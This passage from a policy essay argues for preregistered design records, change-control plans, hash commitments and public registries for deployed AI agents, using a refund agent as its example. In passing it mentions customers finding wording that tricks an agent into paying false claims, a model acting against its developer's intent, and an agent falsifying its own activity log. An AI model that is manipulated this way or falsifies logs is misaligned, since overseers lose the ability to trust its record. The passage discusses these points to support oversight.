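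These figures assume that the retailer notices every error. If its checks catch only half of them, the upper bound after a clean month doubles to 6 in 10,000. If employees read a random 500 of the 10,000 cases and find no errors, the upper bound from that sample is 6 in 1,000, because only those 500 cases count.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. The same model handles every case, so a flaw that causes one wrong refund will probably cause others when the same circumstances recur. As an extreme example, suppose the cases fall into groups of 100, each so similar that the agent gets every case in the group right or every case wrong. Ten thousand clean cases would then amount to 100 independent checks, and the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3 in 100. Even 300,000 clean cases would only rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Real cases are less alike than that, but treating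 them as fully independent is too optimistic.

Customers can also learn from one another. If someone finds wording that persuades the agent to pay a false claim, they can reuse it or post it online. The error rate could then jump after 30 clean months, even though the agent had not changed. Updates to the model would weaken the evidence further, since some of the clean cases would come from an older version.

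By the same arithmetic, a drug trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a particular side effect can only rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000. An agent accumulates cases much faster than most trials recruit patients, and deployers could accumulate them faster still by pooling their results. Thirty retailers using the same agent at the same volume would reach 300,000 cases in one month. But they would need to agree on what counts as a serious error, and a flaw in the shared model could affect them all.

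### What evaluators already propose

Several groups already want AI evaluators to commit to their plans in advance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues propose a checklist, based on a review of 52 papers, that includes two registrations. Developers would first register what a test will measure and how they will choose its tasks, before they build it. Then, before running it, they would register their hypotheses, the thresholds for their conclusions and the results they expect. The first registration addresses the risk that developers will drop tasks after seeing which ones their model fails. This risk hardly arises in a clinical trial that uses an existing instrument, such as a blood pressure monitor.

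Current practice falls far short of this. Reuel and colleagues found no preregistration link for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection, though the absence is less significant because the field for the link is part of their own new format. More worryingly, every agent benchmark result in the collection had neither an evaluation plan nor a statement of the evaluation's limits, two of the details they consider necessary for rerunning such a test.

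Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register a time-stamped plan before collecting data and explain any departures from it in a final report. They would let evaluators keep the registration private or share it only with selected reviewers. Without public access, registration would still discipline the team doing the work, but it wouldn't help a customer check the retailer's claims.

Under the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers state which results would have changed their view of a model's risk, and whether they registered those results beforehand. In the standard's invented example, a company moves its model to a higher risk category if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points and that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. The standard applies only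 to the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while using a poor test.

Predictions offer another way to judge a developer's claims. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan describes how a regulator might use them. The regulator devises new tests related to those the developer has already run, describes them to the developer, and prevents it from trying them on the model. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed. The regulator then runs the tests and counts the correct predictions. A developer that gets only about half of them right probably doesn't understand how its model will behave in new situations, and the regulator might demand more testing or block the model's release.

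Getting half the predictions right is a useful benchmark only if the model passes about half the tests. If it passes 95% of them, a developer could score 95% by predicting success every time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, which would largely solve this because they could make the same easy guess. He also warns that a regulator might punish developers more heavily for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it, which would give them a reason to exaggerate. He acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler than asking for predictions.

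For a company that is already filing a design record, adding a prediction takes almost no extra work. If the retailer expects 92% of cases to end correctly and the actual figure is 80%, readers learn that the agent performed worse than expected and that the retailer's testing was a poor guide to live use.

### Endpoints for the refund agent

An endpoint is ready for registration when the task has clear limits and two people looking at the same case would usually agree on whether the agent made an error. The refund agent meets both conditions, so the retailer can add four entries:

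| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Primary endpoint | The proportion of cases correctly settled 14 days after the customer's first email, among all cases opened in the first three months, including those the agent hands to an employee. In a correctly settled case, the customer has received what our published refund policy provides, no more and no less, and has not had to write again about the same problem. Reviewers who do not know who or what handled each case will judge a random sample of 2,000. |
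| Comparison | The same proportion in a random sample of 2,000 cases that our employees handled in the three months before deployment. We will describe the agent as about as accurate as our employees only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a shortfall of 3 percentage points or more. |
| Harms | The number of cases in which the agent paid the wrong person, sent one customer's details to another, or tried to exceed the $200 limit. Software will check every case for these errors. We will publish each count with its 95% upper bound, and the proportion of sampled customers whom the agent wrongly refused. |
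| Prediction | We expect the agent to settle 92% of cases correctly and to pay the wrong person no more than twice in three months. |

If about 90% of cases end correctly in both periods, samples of 2,000 from each would measure the difference to within about 1.9 percentage points either way. A reviewer might well dispute the permitted shortfall of just under 3 points, since at 10,000 cases a month it could mean nearly 300 more customers with the wrong outcome. If the software finds no payments to the wrong person in 30,000 cases, the retailer can claim that the rate is at most about 1 in 10,000, subject to the doubts about detection and independence.

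Other effects are much harder to register. A customer who gives up after a discouraging reply may look the same in the retailer's logs as a satisfied one. Employees who no longer handle routine complaints may become worse at difficult ones, but there is no agreed way to measure that decline or decide when it is serious. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, and the tasks it is given often have no agreed correct answer. Its developer could register endpoints for a few common uses, but those endpoints would not support a claim about the assistant as a whole.

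With very rare, severe harms, people may agree on what to count but still never see enough cases to establish that the rate is low. For some of these harms, the record can give a limit instead of a rate. If the payment software enforces the $200 limit on every case, refunds at the expected volume cannot exceed $2 million a month, and establishing this does not require a history of months without incident.

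## Locked analysis plans for systems that keep changing

The refund agent's record specifies one main result to be reported, the proportion of cases settled correctly in the first three months. That result describes a single agent only if the retailer is still running the same agent in the thirteenth week as in the first. In a drug trial, the last tablet normally contains the same compound as the first, and researchers also keep most other trial conditions fixed.

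### What a trial locks and when

Researchers settle the protocol before anyone enrols. The statistical analysis plan can follow later, provided they finish it before they see results by treatment group. Blinding makes the later date safe. Suppose a quarter of the patients in a blood pressure trial miss their 12-month reading. A statistician who doesn't know which patients took the drug can still decide how to handle the gaps, because they can't tell which method would make the drug look better. After the last visit, staff check the data, correct mistakes and lock the database so that nobody can edit it. The team learns who took what only after the lock, and then runs the main analysis.

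If the protocol or analysis plan has to change, researchers write a dated amendment, and readers can compare its date with the date of unblinding. A new primary endpoint may be a sensible correction if researchers adopted it before unblinding, but it deserves much more suspicion if they adopted it a week after.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators and companies, explains in *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) why blinding should cover interim results as well as individual patients. If doctors hear that a drug looks weak halfway through, they may enrol fewer people, and patients may stop taking it. The early result could be a fluke, but these reactions would still damage the trial in a way that no statistical adjustment could repair.

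The retailer can copy only part of this. The reviewers who grade its sample won't know who or what handled each case. But its managers will see the agent's work every day, because they must be able to stop it if it starts paying the wrong people. The retailer could let managers watch the harm counts as they come in, while an outside reviewer withholds the graded sample from them until the three months are over.

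### Trials that change by rule

An adaptive trial lets researchers use its early data to change the rest of the trial, as long as the protocol set out the possible changes before the trial began. They might stop the trial early, enlarge it, restrict it to patients who seem to benefit, or drop one of two doses. ICH's guideline doesn't cover unplanned amendments, even those that a trial's independent monitoring committee proposes after surprising early results.

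Planning matters because each look at the data gives an ineffective drug another chance to appear effective. If researchers test halfway through and again at the end, using the 5% threshold both times, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8%. Lowering the threshold to about 2.9% for each test brings that chance back to 5%. ICH warns that when researchers adjust a trial's size in response to an early estimate of the drug's effect, the false positive rate can more than double if the analysis ignores the adjustment.

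Choosing a winner causes another error. The treatment that looks best at the halfway point has probably been lucky as well as good, so its early result tends to overstate its effect. The same would happen if the retailer tried five sets of instructions on 500 different cases each and kept the best. If all five were equally good and settled 90% of cases correctly, the winner's score would be about 1.6 percentage points too high on average. The retailer would need to test the winner on fresh cases to find out how well it performs.

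ICH wants researchers to use judgment when applying the rules in their protocol. Suppose the rule is to continue with the more effective of two doses, but halfway through the trial both work about equally well and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if researchers depart from the rule, and asks them to list beforehand the factors that might lead them to do so.

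The guideline isn't settled. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and Swissmedic's notice on the council's mid-2026 meeting, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, reports the final adoption of a different guideline. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected that adaptive designs seem to need more justification than fixed ones.

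An adaptive trial is a poor match for an agent, because researchers choose among options they can describe before the first patient enrols, such as two doses of a drug. A retailer can't list the model its agent will use next spring as an option if the supplier hasn't built it yet.

### Why an agent resists a lock

Several parts of the refund agent can change separately. The supplier can replace the model, the retailer can reword the instructions, and a payment company can alter the tool that sends the money. The agent's data sources, such as the refund policy, can also change. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the agent will read a new policy, and the definition of a correctly settled case will change. Reviewers would need to judge each case by the policy in force on the day the customer first wrote.

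Researchers may be unable to tell whether a supplier has changed the model they are testing. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested their company's system for writing social media posts. They fixed the test cases, instructions and scoring rules in advance, but the hosting company through which they reached the model gave no permanent identifier for the version it was running, so they could not prove that the same model wrote all the posts.

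Suppose the retailer does get clear notice, and a new model arrives every six weeks. At 10,000 cases a month, each version handles about 14,000 cases before the next replaces it. Even if a version makes no serious errors in those cases, the retailer can only rule out a serious-error rate above about 2 in 10,000, and it has to start counting again with the next version.

The evidence on ordinary mistakes is limited too. Three months covers two complete versions and about a week of a third, so the reviewers' 2,000 cases would include about 920 from each of the first two and 150 from the last. If about 90% of cases end correctly, the retailer can use samples of 920 to measure the difference between two versions to within about 2.7 percentage points. If the share of correct outcomes fell by 2 points, 200 more customers a month would get the wrong outcome, and the retailer would usually fail to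 detect the change.

Combining the versions gives a more precise figure for the period but can hide a decline. If the first version settled 94% of cases correctly and the second 88%, the combined figure would be about 91%, and customers would be left with the worse version. It can also be unclear which version a case should count toward. The endpoint allows 14 days for each case, so the third of cases that open in the last two weeks of a six-week version may end under the next one.

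The retailer could refuse updates for three months. Some suppliers sell dated versions of a model that stay fixed until the supplier retires them. But an old version keeps its flaws, and customers who have found wording that tricks it can keep using that wording. Freezing the agent to keep the statistics clean could leave both the retailer and its honest customers worse off.

### Change control plans for medical devices

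Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI have the same difficulty, and the FDA has the closest thing to a working solution. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can get future changes approved when it applies to sell the device, and then make them without a new application for each one.

The FDA says a plan should have three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The description of modifications might state that the company will retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner. The modification protocol would explain how the company will collect the images, test the retrained software, including the score it must reach, and introduce it in hospitals. The impact assessment would compare the benefits with the risks, such as worse performance on older scanners,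 and describe how the company will reduce those risks.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) says a plan can cover changes to a device's inputs, retraining or a new model architecture, and slight changes in intended use, such as adding a group of patients. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific modifications (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025), so permission to improve the software in general would be too broad. Other changes may still need a new application. The pneumonia company, for example, almost certainly could not use its plan to start diagnosing cancer. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

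If a modified version fails its test, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not use that version. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) highlights this advice and observes that a change control plan describes versions of a system before they exist. Such a plan suits the refund agent better than an adaptive trial does, because the retailer can set the test for next spring's model without knowing what that model will be like.

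The test itself can change, however. If a language model grades the agent's work, an update to the grader could raise the score while the agent stays the same. A second grader may not catch the problem, since *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites early evidence that graders from different model families share errors. The FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards and test data that the manufacturer keeps separate, but it sets no threshold for how accurate such a grader must be. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses the related problem of controlling false positives when an AI system analyses one study after another while its way of deciding keeps changing. Its framework also lets the system hand a study to a human expert. The retailer's plan to use human reviewers for its main result avoids much of this trouble,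 but means grading only a sample.

### A change plan for the refund agent

The retailer could test each new version on 1,000 stored cases before customers meet it. Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference between them. If those make up a share d of the n cases, and the two versions score about the same, the 95% margin of error is roughly

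1.96 × √(d/n)

With d at 8% and n at 1,000, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points. Separate samples of 2,000 cases for each version would give a slightly wider margin.

The drawback of stored cases is that the customers in them can't reply to the new version's emails. The test can show whether the agent makes the right decision about a refund, but not whether the customer would have had to write again. This makes it a surrogate for the primary endpoint, and although it is good enough to keep a bad version away from customers, it can't replace live results.

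Small losses can also add up. If each version only has to perform nearly as well as the one before, eight updates in a year could each lower the share of cases settled correctly by one percentage point and all pass, taking it from 92% to 84%. Comparing every version with the first would prevent this. The retailer would only need the first version's results on the stored cases and wouldn't have to keep the old model running.

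The retailer should also publish the failures, so that readers can see whether only one of ten slightly different versions passed. It should not let the developer see the stored cases.

The retailer's record lacks an important safeguard, because its reviewer can only publish objections, whereas the FDA can refuse to authorise a manufacturer's plan. If the retailer sets an easy test, nobody can stop it from using the plan, although readers will know how easy the test was.

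### Proving that a confidential plan existed

The stored cases contain customers' messages, and the agent's fraud checks would be less useful if fraudsters could read them. ICH similarly suggests keeping the details of a rule for enlarging a trial in a confidential appendix, because someone who knows the rule and the new target size may be able to work out the early result.

A hash commitment lets a company show that a confidential file has not changed since a certain date, without publishing the file. The retailer runs the file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, and puts the code in its public record. Anyone who later receives the file can run the same function and compare the codes. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same code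 as the first. Zhao and colleagues recorded a SHA-256 hash of their 96 test cases before running the models, so that readers with the file can check that the cases stayed the same.

A hash contains no date, so the date has to come from where the hash is published. If the retailer keeps the hash on its own website, it could replace the hash and the file together. Publishing the hash in an independent registry or a newspaper would prevent that. A rival could also guess the contents of a short, predictable file. If the file said only "We expect 92%", the rival could hash the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

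A matching hash doesn't show that the plan was good or that the retailer followed it. Nor does it show whether the retailer had already seen some results when it wrote the plan, or whether there were other plans. The retailer could write a separate plan for each of the eight ways of calculating its speed figure, publish eight hashes, and later reveal only the file behind the best result. To prevent this, a registry could list every hash under the retailer's name and require the retailer to reveal the file behind each one.

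The retailer's record can now deal with change:

| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Versions | A new version begins whenever the model, instructions, tools or data sources change. We will report the primary endpoint for the three months as a whole and for each version, and count each case under the version that sent the first reply. |
| Planned changes | We may move to a newer model from the same supplier, reword the instructions, or update the refund policy. Each new version must first decide 1,000 stored cases. We will use it only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of 3 percentage points or more in correct decisions compared with the first version. We will publish every result, including failures. |
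| Changes that need a new record | A higher refund limit, a new tool, a different supplier's model, or any task other than customers' orders. |
| Confidential files | We publish the SHA-256 hashes of the stored cases and of our fraud checks with this record. The named reviewer holds both files and will confirm, with the results, that they still match. |

The supplier might still change the model without telling the retailer. The retailer might notice if it reran the stored cases every week.

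### The dispute over preregistration in AI research

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, support preregistering AI experiments because they think policymakers can't tell reliable AI findings from flukes. They worry most about researchers who see a result, think of an explanation, and then present it as a prediction. They also note that publications in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedical and clinical research.

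Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams draw examples from other sciences, including cancer biology, where a project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team repeated 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. None of the original studies had a protocol complete enough for others to replicate. This is good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence that preregistration would fix it, because preregistration has had mixed results in psychology and economics. The two authors accept that it can make projects longer and more stressful, though they cite a survey in which researchers recommended it overall. When they wrote, AI journals and conferences did not require preregistration.

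The case against preregistration is older than the 2026 proposals to preregister tests of language models and agents. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language.

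Socart worries that plans will discourage exploration. Researchers studying a multilingual language model found that its knowledge carried over best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how they could have known beforehand that structure would be the interesting factor. Zeny answers that they could have registered the range of factors they meant to explore, or labelled the work exploratory and registered nothing. Plans can also change during a project. Socart replies that registration loses its value if researchers register too many hypotheses or revise their plans too often. This is a serious problem for agents, whose deployers have good reasons to revise often, so the retailer's record limits the changes the retailer can make without filing again.

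Socart also thinks rigid plans could encourage cheating. He imagines two researchers who expect the same method to win. Ann finds that another method is better and reports the result as if she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds some on which his favourite wins. Ann's pretence does less damage than Bob's search, and Socart suspects that forbidding what Ann did would tempt people to do what Bob did. Zeny's solution is to let Ann reclassify her work as exploratory, so that she can report her discovery without pretending she expected it.

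Existing data poses a harder problem. Language researchers usually reuse public datasets, so they can look at the data, notice a pattern and then present it as a prediction. Zeny suggests registering before anyone collects the data. Socart objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few papers introduce a new dataset. Zeny welcomes that limit, because the field relies too heavily on the same benchmarks and would gain from new test data. Socart also questions whether registration would get more negative results published. If journals still prefer positive findings, researchers may register only the studies they are confident will succeed.

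Søgaard and colleagues also observe that a clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, before the first participant is assigned to a treatment, and that language research has no equivalent. A deployed agent does have such a deadline, before its first live case. Until then there are no data from live use, so the retailer can't search them for a measure that makes the agent look good. These two objections therefore have less force against design records than against preregistration in AI research generally. They apply again at every update, though, because by then the retailer has seen how customers behave and may choose its next test accordingly.

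Zhao and colleagues registered four comparisons for a test of their company's own product. The most promising one, on whether the system's posts matched a brand's style, had a p-value of 0.031, which would count as significant by itself. After correction for four comparisons, it was 0.122. They reported that human reviewers' scores leaned the other way on that comparison, and that none of the four results was conclusive. Without the plan, they could have published only the most promising comparison.

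### When testing before release is too late

Whether a record is filed before deployment also depends on what counts as deployment. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that tests tied to public release can come too late. Crash tests work well for cars because the danger begins when people drive them, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might act against its developer's intentions while helping with research.

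METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it wants developers to forecast what their next model will be able to do, test for dangerous abilities before staff use the model widely, and publish how they will decide whether to continue. It also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers, since outsiders can't see whether a company follows its own policy. The developer of a powerful model should therefore file its design record no later than the start of wide internal use. The refund agent can do little harm before it has real customers and money to pay out, so its deadline should be the first live case, including any in a pilot. Otherwise, the retailer could run the agent on a few thousand customers, study the results, and then file a record that appears to predict them.

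Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Delaying a flagship model is costly, so the decision suggests that OpenAI took those standards seriously. If OpenAI had published the tests and the pass mark before running the tests, anyone could compare the decision with that earlier promise. If it hadn't, then when a later model passes, outsiders can't tell whether the model is better or the pass mark is lower. OpenAI could keep the test questions secret and still let outsiders tell the difference by publishing the pass mark and a hash of the questions in advance.

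## Public registries: who files, when, and why they comply

OpenAI could publish a pass mark on its own website, and the retailer could publish the refund agent's record on its site. Either company could also edit its page a year later without telling anyone, whereas someone else controls the pages in a public registry.

### What a registry adds to a published document

When a company files an entry, the registry gives it a unique number, which a customer can quote in a complaint or a lawyer can put in a contract to identify the agent. The registry also records the date it received the entry and keeps every earlier version. If a retailer raises its agent's refund limit from $200 to $500, readers can still find the old limit and the date it changed.

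The most valuable thing a registry would add is a count of everything companies have begun, because readers could then see how many results are missing. Suppose 40 retailers deploy refund agents, 25 publish results, and 22 of those 25 met their targets. The published results would show a success rate of 88%. If all 40 retailers had registered, readers would know that 15 results were missing and that the true rate could be anywhere from 55%, if all 15 agents failed, to 93%, if they all succeeded. Turner and colleagues could identify the 23 unpublished antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a list of all 74.

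A registry doesn't show who failed to register. Finding them requires a second list, kept by someone with a separate reason to know about the project. In the Danish study of outcome switching, the ethics committees' files served as that list. For AI agents, the companies that supply the models or handle the payments could provide it.

### Why researchers complied

Trinquart and colleagues estimate that the share of published trials that were registered roughly doubled in the ten years after the journal editors' rule took effect. Congress also tightened the law in 2007, so the increase can't be attributed to the editors' rule alone. But the editors' rule applied to researchers in any country who wanted to publish in those journals, whereas US law was narrower in scope.

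Publication in a leading journal helps researchers win jobs and grants, and the rule made it depend on registration, which took little effort. Researchers had to register a trial before they enrolled anyone, when they didn't yet know whether the results would be worth publishing. Anyone who hoped to publish a success therefore had to register the failures too, including trials that never produced an article.

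The editors also had little to lose by refusing a paper. Eleven journals acted together, so none risked losing a good unregistered trial to another in the group, and checking for a registration number took almost no time. Researchers whose trials lacked proper registration could still try to publish in another journal, and Blanco and colleagues found that most succeeded.

### Who could refuse an unregistered agent

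Few companies deploying agents care about publishing in a medical journal, but a government could make them comply by withholding access to the market. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes penalties for commercial buyers who use an advanced AI model without checking that its developer has registered it. Employers already face similar penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country. Under the proposal, developers, including foreign ones, would have to register to keep their customers. If buyers' software checked the registration each time it used the model, a regulator could quickly stop the model's use by suspending its registration.

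Hadfield would extend the duty to those who deal with AI agents. That is reasonable for companies whose software can check a registration number automatically, but a customer shouldn't have to look up a retailer's refund agent before asking for $40 back for a lost parcel. The retailer's payment company is better placed to check, because it has to give the agent access before the agent can send money, and it could ask for the number first.

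Public procurement would reach fewer agents but might not need a new law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments buy only from AI suppliers that explain who can stop their systems and who outside the company checks them. A government could also require a registration number in the same tender. The retailer sells nothing to the government, so this requirement would affect it only if its supplier also had public-sector customers and decided to register all its agents.

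Insurers have a financial reason to want records. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) argues that registration would give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and that the insurance market could sustain registration without a government mandate. An insurer might charge the retailer less if the agent's record included a hard limit on refunds. But insurers care about claims they may have to pay. A customer wrongly refused a $40 refund will probably give up rather than sue, so the insurer has little reason to ask about wrong refusals. The insurer could also read the record privately, without the public ever seeing it.

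App stores could refuse to list unregistered agents, but unlike journals, stores that earn commission would lose money by refusing. The refund agent wouldn't need an app store anyway, because customers reach it by email. Dyson's *A critical and timely question* describes a related plan for internet addresses. An organisation called ACF hopes to run the ".agent" ending and require agents that use it to register and prove their identity. A developer who disliked the rules could choose another ending, so the plan would compel developers to register only if websites began turning away agents without a ".agent" address.

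Websites can't easily recognise AI agents yet. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had stable, published details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests in a way that let websites verify where they came from.

The suppliers of AI models resemble the 11 journals most closely. Almost all the agents in the index use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three companies could ask their business customers for a registration number. They would have more to lose than the journals did. If OpenAI and Anthropic turned away unregistered customers, Google could take the business, and all three would be enforcing a registry that also covered their own agents. A legal duty on all model suppliers would stop any of them from gaining customers by not requiring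 registration. For the refund agent, the payment company looks best placed to require registration, because the agent can't pay refunds without it and the company would check before the agent handles its first case.

### Registration and approval

Registration makes a plan public but, unlike approval, gives no one the power to forbid it. The FDA decides whether a drug is safe to sell; ClinicalTrials.gov does not. The FDA also keeps simpler registers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of facilities that handle food for Americans, which must supply their names, addresses, contact details and types of food.

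People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean an agency that must approve powerful systems before their release. The main argument for requiring approval is that a company can honestly register a dangerous plan. If the retailer registered an agent that could pay $50,000 per case with no fraud checks, a registry without powers of approval would publish the entry but could not block the agent. That might be tolerable because the retailer would bear most of the resulting losses. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, other people would bear the harm, and an accurate entry would do little to protect them.

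The main argument against approval is that nobody yet knows what the agency should test. Hadfield contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies can draw on established science to decide which risks to examine and how to analyse a trial. Tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour from AI models are largely ad hoc and keep changing with the models. An agency might therefore approve models on weak evidence or delay them for no good reason. McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register before deployment, but not to obtain a licence or meet a standard. Such a registry could start sooner and collect evidence for later rules. But the same uncertainty makes it risky to let every model go ahead, so it does not settle the dispute in favour of registration alone.

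Some proposals fall between registration and licensing. Under Hadfield's scheme, a developer could start without permission, but the government could suspend the registration if a serious danger emerged. This is close to a licence that every developer receives automatically and can later lose. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, such as no increase in the risk of a biological attack, and license private firms to work out the technical requirements. AI companies would choose one of these firms and follow its rules. Companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient firm, so the government would have to keep checking that each firm's methods achieved the outcome.

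Registration seems enough for the refund agent, because the design limits refunds to $2 million a month and the retailer would bear most of the cost of overpayment. Requiring approval is easier to justify when a mistake could kill people who never dealt with the company. A registry should also state clearly that it has not approved the entries, or companies may advertise their registration numbers as if they were safety certificates.

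### What the public can read about agents now

The AI Agent Index shows how much developers disclose when nobody requires it. For each of 30 widely used agents, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information, such as who makes the agent, which tools it can use and how a user can stop it. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

The gaps were much worse for safety. Each agent had eight fields on topics such as safety testing and known incidents, and 135 of the 240 fields across all agents had no public information. The share of empty safety fields was 44% for chat agents, 60% for agents that operate a web browser, and 66% for agents that businesses set up to automate their work. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI's agent and Manus each had information in only one.

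Many companies publish safety tests of the underlying model, but an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its memory and the limits on what it may do. Only four agents had a safety document that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By comparison, nine had published scores on capability benchmarks. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 agents operating at the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

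An empty field doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and what the companies told them. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments. With a registry, a company would have to fill in the field or leave a visible blank under its own name.

The index also covers products, but the public often needs to know about a particular use. For example, it includes HubSpot's tool for building business agents but not the agents that customers build with it. It leaves out agents limited to one kind of work and agents that companies use only internally. The refund agent would not qualify for an entry, even though it would handle 10,000 cases a month.

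### System cards, reward reports and safety cases

Companies already have many formats for documenting AI systems. Staufer and colleagues list 12, including three that overlap with a design record. A system card describes a finished system, its safeguards and its test results. A reward report explains what a learning system is set up to optimise and why, and its writers update it as the system changes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

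| Document | When companies write it | What it might contain for the refund agent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Around release, after testing | How often false claims fooled the agent in tests | Which tests the developer planned and then dropped |
| Reward report | At the design stage, with later updates | Why the retailer values correct refunds above speed, and when it will review that choice | Whether the agent met a target that the retailer had fixed in advance |
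| Safety case | Before a decision to deploy | An argument that no case can cost more than $200, with tests of the payment block | How often the agent wrongly refuses honest customers |

The reward report comes closest to a design record, because its writers state a purpose early and keep a history of changes. The safety case is stronger on severe harms, because its writers must explain why the harm won't happen, not just report that it hasn't happened so far. But they are trying to show that the system is safe, which gives them a reason to omit evidence against it. The retailer could use material from all three documents in its record, but it would still need a registry, because none of these formats provides an independent date or a count of the agents whose developers published nothing.

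### Proposals for registering models and agents

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* contains the proposal closest to medical trial registration, an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov". Organisations would have to register new AI products and major updates before release and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects. The assessments could be small pilots or simulations and need not cost as much as a drug trial. High-risk systems would also have to meet safety and trust thresholds before deployment, so the registry would have a power of approval that ClinicalTrials.gov lacks. In the one-page proposal, Hill doesn't explain who would set the thresholds.

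McKernon and colleagues want national registries of the most advanced models. Developers would report each model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security, its functions and any test results. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year, and those who failed to comply could face a fine based on their turnover. Entries would mostly be confidential. Hadfield, one of the co-authors, says the registries would let the government see what companies are building, just as tax authorities see private accounts.

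Agents need a public register, in Hadfield's view, because anyone who deals with one may need to know whom to sue. Several other proposals share this aim and borrow from company law:

- Werbach proposes three levels of registration. At the lowest, an agent gets a unique identifier. At the next, it gets a defined legal status with protections that encourage companies to register voluntarily. At the highest, its backers post a bond and agree in advance on how to resolve disputes.
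- *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, through which agents would do business. A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and the digital keys that prove an agent is acting for it.
- Fortune (2026) carries a proposal for Delaware, the US state with the most experience in company law, to create an "artificial intelligence company" that would give an autonomous system a legal identity and make it a target for claims.

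*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing technical identification systems can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. The paper's design would link each registered agent to a legal person and check its actions against legal terms as it works.

The phrase "agent registry" can also mean just a technical directory that helps software find agents and see what they can do. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five of these directories. *AgentHub* (2025) draws lessons from the registries that programmers use to share code, such as digitally signed entries, public logs and rules for withdrawing a faulty version. A registry of design records should copy those features. But customers who read an agent's name, address and abilities in a directory still wouldn't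 know how often the retailer expected it to be wrong.

Company registration has the same gap. A customer can learn from it which company to sue, which is important, but not whether the company changed its definition of success after seeing the results. The agent register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose goes further. Each agent would have a named owner, who would state its purpose in one line. The agent would get only the permissions it needed for that purpose and would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it. Separate software would record what the agent did, since an agent might falsify its own log.

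The expiry date deals with a problem that drug trials seldom have. A trial ends, but an agent can keep following its instructions after the person who set it up has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They warn that the survey is rough, because a company that sells control tools commissioned it. Their register still has no primary endpoint, although elsewhere in the paper they cite medical preregistration as a model for deciding before a review begins what counts as a pass.

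### The European Union's database of high-risk systems

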